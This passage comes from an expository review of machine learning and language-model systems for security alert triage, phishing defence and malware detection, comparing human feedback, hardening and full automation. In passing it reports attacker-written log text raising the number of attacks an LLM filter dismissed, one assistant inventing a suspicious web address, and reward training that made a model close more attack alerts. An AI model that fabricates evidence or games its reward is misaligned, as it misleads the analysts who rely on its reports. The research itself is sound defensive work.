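The perfect scores are based on few attacks. A system that missed 45% of attacks would still have a one in twenty chance of catching all five in the last row. For suspicious programs, the model with the rules caught all 40 attacks among the past alerts but only about 80% of the 60 later ones. Without the rules, the same model caught 77% of those 60, so the rules helped only slightly. Two other methods of automatically rewriting a model's instructions caught only 49% and 58%.

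A change in an organisation's software can make the system pass more harmless password alerts to analysts. In the later period, about 88% of the harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared before, such as new security tools. The system closed only 47% of these, compared with 87.5% of those from familiar programs. The extra alerts took up analysts' time, but the change caused no missed attacks.

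REFINE's labels are analysts' everyday verdicts, so when an analyst wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the attack is labeled harmless and the model learns to repeat the mistake. REFINE also assumes that nobody tampers with the alerts or labels, though an aggressive attacker would try to.

### Why models close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent receives one alert and must find the evidence itself in the recorded logs of a four-day attack. Of its 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. They compared five ways of organising the same model's work, including repeated searching, a majority vote over several investigations and two kinds of self-review. The simplest approach, making a few searches and then answering, did best overall but still wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst approach closed 70.2%.

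The records of these investigations point to three causes. First, the models treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, but 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five approaches, 18% of the alerts closed after empty searches were attacks, the same share as in the whole test, so finding nothing had not made these alerts less likely to be attacks.

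Self-review also introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The models searched no harder before closing an alert than before passing it on, although nobody may look at a closed alert again.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, the system that handled the mail login. One model investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third model can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless or if the search was sufficiently complete. AIDA closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the five simpler approaches sent 8.5% to 14%.

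A smaller test suggests that the investigating model's search instructions, rather than the debate between models, account for most of the additional attacks caught. The test included 54 attack alerts, and the investigating model alone caught 50, as many as the full system. Adding the other two models reduced the number of harmless alerts passed on from five to one.

AIDA's results may also overstate how well it works. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, triggered when the attacker scanned a website. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for other services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights, which matter much more. It also forwarded about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At the Illinois centre, which received at least 24,000 alerts a day, that rate would produce about 280 daily false alarms.

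Results also depend on the model. The main tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did as well in the smaller test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can investigate whole incidents. It gave 11 models 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which address had scanned the network. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered 82% of an incident's questions on average but solved only 8 of the 25 incidents completely. Early errors carried over into later questions. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from recorded traffic could not answer questions about that file. Other errors came from wrong commands or from stopping at the first obvious clue.

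These scores are improving quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 58%, while the best models in the test are from 2025, and stronger ones are now available. Jajodia and colleagues also ran four models on 135 alerts, 80 of them false, and found that they generally performed well. But each model received the relevant traffic recording with the alert, whereas models in ALERT-BENCH had to find the evidence themselves. Much of the difficulty of triage may therefore be in finding the evidence.

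### Limits on what a model may close

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted how many detected attacks analysts never see when a language model filters their alerts. The study simulates a network of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems, with 26 types of attack. In one two-day test, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false positives a day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 each removed about 90% of the false positives. However, Flash-Lite also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%). Text that attackers can write into the logs increased the number of attacks lost this way.

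Canale then put a fixed policy in front of the model. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as do alerts that the detectors give a risk of 0.9 or more. The model judges the rest, but it can close an alert only if it classifies the alert as harmless with a confidence of at least 0.9.

In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. The pipeline therefore kept 61% of all attacks, while false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, the pipeline kept 57% of attacks, and the model dismissed 4 of the 23 that depended on its verdict.

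Better detectors contributed more to this result than the confidence rule. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when triaging alerts from a simple set of detectors and 67% with a better set, at the same number of false positives. Removing the rules on confidence and risk would have lost only four more of the 209 attacks and avoided 2.5 false positives a day.

The pipeline caught 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned the detection rules for, but only 17% of attacks of the types held out from tuning. The model lost no attacks in those three periods, so the gap comes entirely from the detectors, which raised no alerts for the missed attacks.

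A policy that relies on the model's stated confidence also needs that confidence to match how often the model is right. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The two Google models scored 0.25 and 0.18. A smaller model, which Canale trained on 1,208 labelled alerts, always gave a confidence of 0.9 because every training example used that value. The confidence rule therefore never stopped it, and it missed 15 of the 25 attacks left to it. After a second training pass on the same examples, it missed none but let through 10.2 false positives a day.

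Canale also trained this model by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a harmless alert. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns (1 − p) − p on average and reviewing earns 0.5p, so closing is better whenever p is below 0.4. These points treat a missed attack as only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review, whereas the earlier example of the review rule treated it as 500 times as bad. Before this training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types. Afterward it closed 43% to 86% of them, depending on which of the six training runs was tested. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but could not test this directly.

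The simulation makes detection easier in some ways, because it contains about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real network of that size would see, and every system keeps complete logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the pipelines found the test intruders only once while producing no more than 100 false positives a day.

### A companion that leaves the decision to analysts

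*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps analysts investigate alerts but does not close them. Two doctoral students worked for 14 months as analysts in a university's operations centre and based the assistant on the work they did there. It looks up an outside address in threat databases, finds which internal machine contacted it, traces the machine to its owner and drafts a report. It can read the centre's systems but not change them, and it runs on the centre's own hardware so that sensitive data stays there. Analysts can edit its instructions, question its findings and rerun an investigation. They make the final decision and sign the report.

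At first, analysts hardly used the assistant. They didn't trust its written summaries of database results, and one repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each result, which the language model could not have invented. Analysts used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the two months after it. By the last four weeks of the study, it handled 48% of the centre's tickets.

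Six experienced analysts used the assistant on the 108 tickets, although three of them handled 100 of the tickets. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Most disagreements arose when the assistant marked an alert uncertain. It did so for 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of network tunnel that is common at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up.

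Analysts gave feedback through the model's instructions. When analysts wrote their own instructions, the typical final report kept 98% of the draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The increase may be partly due to differences between the analysts who wrote their own instructions and those who didn't.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They compared recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took before they had the assistant. One analyst took 7.6 minutes on a typical ticket, compared with an estimated 15 before. Another took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, so the saving on an average ticket could be smaller.

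No independent analyst checked the verdicts, so the study doesn't measure whether they were correct. The reported counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's "harmless" verdicts. Either the assistant was right every time or analysts rarely questioned an alert it had cleared. They did check some of its other claims. One analyst discovered that it had invented a suspicious web address, but only by asking where the address came from.

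### Who notices a wrongly closed alert

Human-in-the-loop learning requires analysts to give verdicts on the system's own decisions. Verdicts they gave before the model was in use are ordinary training labels, like those used to train a spam filter. If the model closes some alerts and nobody checks them, it is a fully automated classifier for those alerts, even if people decide all the others.

| System | Who closes an alert | How people's verdicts change the system |
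|---|---|---|
| REFINE | The model, under its written rules | Recent verdicts produce new rules when checks reveal a problem |
| AIDA | The model | They don't |
| Canale's pipeline | Mostly the model, within a fixed policy | They don't |
| University assistant | An analyst | Analysts edit its instructions |

In the first three systems, analysts see the alerts that the model passes on, so they soon notice unnecessary ones. Nobody notices that the model wrongly closed an alert unless the same attack raises another one or causes visible damage. Retraining on analysts' decisions doesn't correct these mistakes, because of the same selection bias as in active learning.

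Audits of closed alerts restore the missing feedback. Suppose a model closes 10,000 alerts a day, five of which are attacks. Analysts who audit 100 closed alerts a day at random will find a missed attack about once in 20 days. Stratified sampling helps here too. Suppose four of the five attacks are among 500 alerts that the model closed after its searches returned nothing. If 80 of the 100 audits come from that group, analysts will find about two missed attacks every three days. The other 20 audits should be drawn at random from the remaining closed alerts, so that an attacker can't rely on any kind of closed alert going unaudited.

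Audits can expose a bad model much more easily than they can prove a good one safe. If analysts check n randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3/n of all closed alerts. To show that the share is below one in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 closed alerts without finding an attack, which would take 250 hours at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour. Even then, a model that closes 10,000 alerts a day could miss up to ten attacks a day.

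Analysts should judge audited alerts without seeing the model's verdict or its explanation, because otherwise they may agree only out of deference. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 security practitioners, drew up a checklist for good alert reports and had a language model grade reports against it. Such grades might help choose which alerts to audit. A closed alert with a poorly supported report would be a good candidate, but a model can also write a convincing report for a wrong verdict.

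The team can also check detection with simulated attacks, without waiting for an intruder. Canale suggests running them every night and investigating any drop in detection. The simulations measure recall directly, but only for attacks the team thought to simulate.

REFINE writes new rules immediately if it finds a single missed attack in a sample of closed alerts or a large drop in accuracy. It takes the examples from recent verdicts and discards old ones, because an address that once signalled an attack may be harmless after the firewall blocks it. An attack from last year may then drop out of the examples, and the new rules might miss it if it returns. A team could keep a separate set of serious past attacks for testing and manually remove those that no longer matter.

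## Comparing analysts, games and full automation

A security team can train its detector on its analysts' verdicts, train it against a simulated opponent, or let a classifier decide alone. A language model that closes alerts without review is an example of the third design. The table compares the three designs in their pure forms, although most systems in use combine them.

| | Learning from analysts | Game-theoretic training | Full automation |
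|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Minutes for one alert, hours to weeks for the model | Immediate if training covered the disguise | Immediate for familiar attacks |
| Cost per decision | Several dollars for each review | Very low, but more false positives | Very low |
| Unseen attacks | Analysts may recognise them if the system selects them | Catches only what the attacker model includes | Often misses them |
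| Exposure to evasion | High until the next update | Low inside the attacker model, high outside it | High |
| Exposure to poisoning | High, through events, reports and the choice of what to label | Low with fixed data, but attackers can fake their preferences | Low with fixed data, high if the model learns from its own output |
| Explaining a decision | An analyst can give reasons, though they may be wrong | Difficult, especially for random decisions | Easy for simple rules, difficult for complex models |

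### What a delay costs

Suppose a phishing campaign reaches 10,000 people evenly over 20 hours, and the current filter misses every message. If an analyst takes four hours to label the message and retraining takes two, 3,000 people will have received it before the new filter is ready. The new filter can protect at most the other 7,000.

A classifier that the provider hardened in advance by retraining it on simulated evasions might stop 80% of the messages from the start. Without any labels, 2,000 people would receive the message. If the provider also did the same retraining on labels after six hours, 600 would.

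However, a hardened filter flags more legitimate mail every day, even without a campaign. If the provider handles a million legitimate messages a day and hardening raises the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, the filter blocks 1,000 more of them daily. When the provider also retrains, hardening spares 2,400 people per campaign. The filter therefore blocks about 0.4 extra messages per person spared if there is a campaign every day, about 4 if there is one every ten days, and about 42 if there is one every hundred days.

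Faster labelling makes hardening less valuable. If labelling and retraining took one hour instead of six, the message would reach only 500 people without hardening, and hardening would spare 400 of them. At one campaign every ten days, the provider would then block 25 extra legitimate messages for each person spared.

This assumes that the message stays the same. A spammer who rewrites it whenever the filter changes would reach all 10,000 people despite the labels. The hardened filter would still stop 80% if its training covered the rewritten versions.

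### How long attacks last

The 20 hours in the example are realistic. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied phishing pages that imitated one large financial company. Many of these pages loaded images from the company's servers, so its logs recorded 4.8 million visits by victims in a year. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last.

But victims did not arrive evenly. Anti-phishing organisations detected the average attack just under nine hours after the first victim's visit. By then 63% of the victims had visited, compared with 41% at an even rate. If arrivals were steady until detection, a campaign with 10,000 victims and this pattern would reach about 4,300 of them in its first six hours, instead of 3,000.

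Protection also took time to spread after detection. Browser warnings reduced the attacks' success to 72% of its earlier level after one hour, 44% after two hours, and below 10% after about seven hours.

The largest tenth of phishing attacks drew 89% of the victims, so the average campaign is a poor guide to where the harm occurs. Nine of the ten largest campaigns lasted at least four days. A six-hour cycle of labelling and retraining could in principle have protected most of those victims. But many phishing sites show a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security company's crawler, so an analyst's verdict on one page may not help software find the next.

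In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of targets. They checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour after an industry group listed them. The addresses stayed online for a median of 5.5 hours and a mean of 54 hours. For pages imitating the US Postal Service, the median was only 1.8 hours. More than half of the sites would therefore have disappeared before a six-hour cycle finished.

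A campaign can continue after one of its sites goes offline. In one campaign against Instagram users, the attackers changed the address to which they redirected victims nine times in 24 hours. Adding one address to a blocklist is of little use against them, but a verdict may still work at the next address if it is used to train a classifier to recognize what the page looks like.

Other measurements differ because they time different things. *INFERMAL* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed up for about an hour on average, whether or not the researchers reported them. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between a phishing domain's registration and its appearance on a blocklist. These findings can both be true because an attacker can register a domain long before using it.

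Some phishing campaigns are too short for any labelling cycle. *Phishing emails*, a news article about Google's research, reports that bulk campaigns last 13 hours, but those aimed at a few people in one company last seven minutes. Only a defence already in place could stop the seven-minute campaigns.

Intruders have also become faster. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals' average breakout time, which is how long they take to move from the first machine they enter to others, fell from about 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, an analyst needs 30 minutes to get through six alerts. If six alerts are ahead of the one about the intruder, an intruder moving at the average speed will have reached another machine before the analyst reads it.

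Criminal groups often sell or pass on their access to others, who then install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, the median time before such a hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance.

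Spies stay in networks much longer than most intruders. Mandiant's median dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before detection, was 122 days for espionage and 14 days for all intrusions. One piece of spying software stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. A verdict that takes a week is still useful against these intruders. Both companies mostly see incidents that customers bring to them, so their figures may not represent all intrusions.

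### What a decision costs

Paubox's *Phishing costs less per message but more overall* (2026) reports a survey by Osterman Research in which security staff spent 23.2 minutes, or $27.51, on each phishing email, down from 27.5 minutes and $31.32 in 2022. Although each email took less time, the share of working hours that teams spent on phishing rose from 33.5% to 36.5%. The newer survey had only 128 respondents, and Paubox is a vendor.

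At the same hourly rate, a five-minute alert review costs about $6. That is affordable for 200 alerts a day but impossible for email at Google's scale. Gmail was blocking more than 100 million phishing emails a day in 2019 (Bursztein and Oliveira, 2019, *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them*). At 23 minutes each, handling them would take almost five million people working eight-hour days.

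Training labels cost less per decision because each one affects many later decisions. If a team bought 200 labels a month at $27.51 each and the model made a million decisions a month, the labels would add about half a cent to each decision. A difficult malware label would cost more.

A hardened classifier needs few labels, but analysts may have to review the extra messages it blocks. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 extra messages blocked each day would cost about $6,000 a day. If the provider doesn't review them, the burden falls on the people whose messages disappear.

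Explanations matter most when someone challenges a decision. An analyst can explain a block, answer questions and reverse it, while random decisions are the hardest to justify to the people they affect. Ndichu and colleagues describe tools that show how much each feature contributed to a model's score, but find that many fit poorly into analysts' software and slow down live investigations. They also warn that when staff can't see why a system suppressed an alert, they tend to trust the system either too much or too little.

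### Hardening and labels together

Hardening and fresh labels solve different problems, and careless use of one can undo the other. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on Android malware with a simulated attacker that learns which changes help a program escape detection. Against seven detectors without special defences, the attacker succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, even though it saw only their verdicts.

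After training on the attacker's evasions, a detector let through fewer than 17% of attacks, even though the attacker could now see inside it. The protection also held against a second attack program, but it weakened when the attacker gained new ways of changing a program. Training against the second attack program instead left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the first, stronger attacker, so the choice of simulated opponent matters a great deal.

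Hardening did not stop ordinary drift. When McFadden and colleagues retrained hardened detectors on newly labelled apps, general performance recovered but resistance to evasion fell. Their combined method, robust active learning, kept both benefits. A team that hardens its detector once and then retrains it monthly on analysts' verdicts alone may therefore lose much of the protection without noticing, because ordinary test scores will look good.

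The structure of a classifier can rule out some evasions. Many malware detectors in effect add up the weights of the features they find, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. Suppose a program has two suspicious features that score 4 and 3, and the attacker adds ten harmless ones that score −1 each. The total falls from 7 to −3, but a detector that uses the highest score instead of the sum still gives the program a 4.

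*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a detector built on this principle, with a final stage that can never lower the score when someone adds a feature. The detector ran for 30 simulated months with regular labelling, including a setting in which the attacker's programs entered the labelling process. None of five kinds of attack evaded it, and under attack it had the highest F1 score of all the detectors compared. An earlier detector of this type lost about 13% of its detection rate to gain robustness.

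Herzog and colleagues' guarantee covers only attackers who add content to a program, not those who remove or obfuscate parts of it. In their data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. An ordinary detector uses a fixed list of features and ignores new ones until someone updates the list. Their detector instead uses a general language model to turn any feature's name into numbers, so it can take new features into account, though it may still misjudge them.

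### Whether people help most against attackers who adapt

The 2016 forecast by Jiang and colleagues implies that human feedback is especially valuable against adaptive attackers. This is true only if analysts have enough time, notice attacks that models miss, and deliver their verdicts before the attacker changes tactics. Attackers must also be unable to corrupt the verdicts easily.

Analysts can notice things that models miss, because they know the organisation and can ask a colleague whether a strange login was theirs. But they see only the attacks that the system selects, plus the few that random audits find. Their judgement therefore adds most when cases come from several independent detectors, or from colleagues and customers who report problems.

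Whether an analyst's verdict comes in time to be useful depends on whether attackers reuse their methods. A verdict can't help the targets of a seven-minute campaign, but it may help the attacker's next target. PatternEx, the company behind AI2, relied on this by using feedback from one customer to update the models of all its customers daily, according to MIT News' *A human-machine collaboration to defend against cyberattacks*. Bursztein and Oliveira found that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocked were new variations. Earlier verdicts may still help against such emails, since Gmail's existing defences must have detected something in them to block them.

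Screening verdicts for poisoning delays their use. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard may hold new data back for 24 hours, while the average phishing campaign lasts 21. In a shared system, a poisoned update also reaches every customer as fast as a correct one. No single delay is best against both short campaigns and patient poisoners.

Analysts' shortage of time is the hardest problem to solve, because attackers can automate their work and analysts mostly can't. CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity in 2025 from adversaries who use AI. Attackers can also deliberately flood the alert queue. Ndichu and colleagues add that tired analysts' verdicts may contain the errors that a learning system should correct. Selecting alerts better lets analysts use their time more effectively, but their time is still limited.

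Human feedback is therefore most promising against attackers who are slow or who repeat themselves, such as spies, fraud rings and malware families. When a one-time attack is over within a few minutes, people have little opportunity to help, however adaptive the attacker is.

### Whether full automation is enough

One argument for full automation is its speed and scale, since a classifier can process a million events before an analyst has read one. Most attacks also resemble earlier ones, other layers of defence may catch those that don't, and a model such as *ADAPT* can update itself using its own predictions.

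Email filtering is the best evidence for this view. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 and credits improved automated controls. Operations centres provide some evidence too. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues cite a tool that caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts in one company, with a false positive rate of 0.001%, although some of them had built it.

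Email filtering is less automatic than it looks, however. Users mark messages as spam, engineers study new tricks, and Bursztein and Oliveira themselves wrote that phishing requires "humans and machines to adapt very quickly". Recipients can also delete and report spam that the filter misses, but nobody is left to catch an intrusion alert that software has wrongly closed. A count of blocked messages also leaves out the ones that got through.

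Attackers may respond to a strong filter by leaving the channel it protects. As email phishing declined, voice phishing rose to 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated and became the second most common way in. Criminals call an IT help desk and persuade someone to let them past the login checks, and even a perfect email classifier can't detect those calls.

There are also clear failures. Google Safe Browsing, the list that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use to warn people about dangerous sites, contained only 18.4% of the phishing addresses that Lee and colleagues followed. It took 4.5 days on average to add the ones it did list, and 84% of the phishing sites had gone by then. It still did better than seven other major blocklists. Lee and colleagues checked a downloadable version of the list, so browsers that consult Google in real time may block more.

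Evasion has also defeated deployed classifiers. Herzog and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers got past a phishing classifier then used in Chrome by adding content typical of harmless pages. In alert triage, even the best of the simple approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed 40% of real attack alerts. Letting a model update itself does not solve these problems, because it can reinforce the model's mistakes.

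Full automation is reasonable where a single error does little harm and someone outside the system reports it. Neither condition usually holds for the rare attack that can shut down a company.

### How deployed systems combine the designs

Most practical systems divide events by confidence. Software blocks clear attacks and passes clearly harmless events, analysts review the uncertain cases, and random audits check the automatic decisions. Google's advertisement system has worked this way since before 2016. Ndichu and colleagues describe commercial products that also use a model's confidence to decide whether to close an alert, send it to an analyst or isolate the affected machine.

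Analysts can also judge groups of alerts instead of single ones. DeepCASE, another system in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, groups alerts that were preceded by similar events. Analysts label a group once, and the system applies that label to the alerts in it. On real company data, this reduced analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. In theory, an attacker could insert events that move an attack into a harmless group.

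MIT News reports that PatternEx's commercial product found ten times as many threats as a generic anomaly detector for the same number of daily alerts, and still found more when the detector could raise five times as many alerts. The detector is a weak baseline because it never learns from feedback and so repeats its false alarms.

The review rule assumes that an event can wait for the analyst, so it needs to change for very fast intrusions, which can spread while an alert waits. One solution is to isolate the machine at once and let an analyst confirm or undo the decision. Suppose a missed intrusion causes a loss of 1,000, and so does wrongly shutting down a server for good. Software without an analyst should then act only when the probability of an attack exceeds 50%. If an analyst can restore the server within half an hour, and the interruption causes a loss of only 20, the software should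 isolate it whenever the probability exceeds about 2%. An attacker could trigger isolations on purpose, so the team needs to limit how many important servers the software may isolate at once.

Blocking threats quickly but training the model slowly eases the conflict between responding fast and resisting poisoning. A new verdict can trigger a narrow, temporary blocking rule within minutes, while the main model learns from the event only after a delay and further checks. If the verdict was wrong or the event was meant to poison the model, the team deletes one rule instead of repairing the model.

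The best mix depends on the attack:

- **Bulk spam and phishing** favour automatic filtering with frequent updates. Hardening is worthwhile if campaigns are common enough to justify the daily false positives. Analysts should spend their time on disputed messages and audits.
- **Card fraud** suits random thresholds, and analysts can review uncertain payments if customers can tolerate a short wait.
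- **Malware in an app store** allows time for labels. The store should harden the detector again whenever it retrains on new labels, and include some randomly chosen apps.
- **Ransomware and other fast intrusions** need automatic containment first and human review afterwards.
- **Espionage** favours skilled analysts, long-lasting logs and partly random inspections, because the intruder may stay for months and try to look normal.

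Small organisations may not have enough analysts for any of these combinations. They can buy shared detection from a company that serves many customers, but they then depend on verdicts they can't check.

### The comparison nobody has run

A fair test would set the same adaptive attacker against all three designs and give each design the same total budget for analysts and computing. It would measure missed attacks, false positives and delays, and let the attacker try both evasion and poisoning. None of the studies described here does this. REPLICANT comes closest, because it exposes hardened and relabelled detectors to the same attacker, but it uses labelled collections of apps instead of working analysts.

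The wider literature has the same gap. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only 9 used real operational data or a live deployment. They classed 55 as pure automation, 25 as support for analysts and 7 as systems in which people and software learn from each other. Few studies tested an attacker who adapts, and none of the categories isolates the effect of feedback against such an attacker.

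Such tests are difficult to run. Recorded attacks don't respond to a new defence, and companies can't randomly assign real attackers to different detectors. People can play attackers and defenders in an exercise, but Lange, Kott and colleagues (2017), in *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense*, note that such wargames are hard to repeat and generalise from. Each team plays differently, and the players learn from the first round.

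Running a simulated attacker against copies of one network would make the comparison repeatable. Human analysts would still have to handle the alerts in at least some of the runs, because simulating them would mean assuming their speed and accuracy, which are part of what the comparison should measure.
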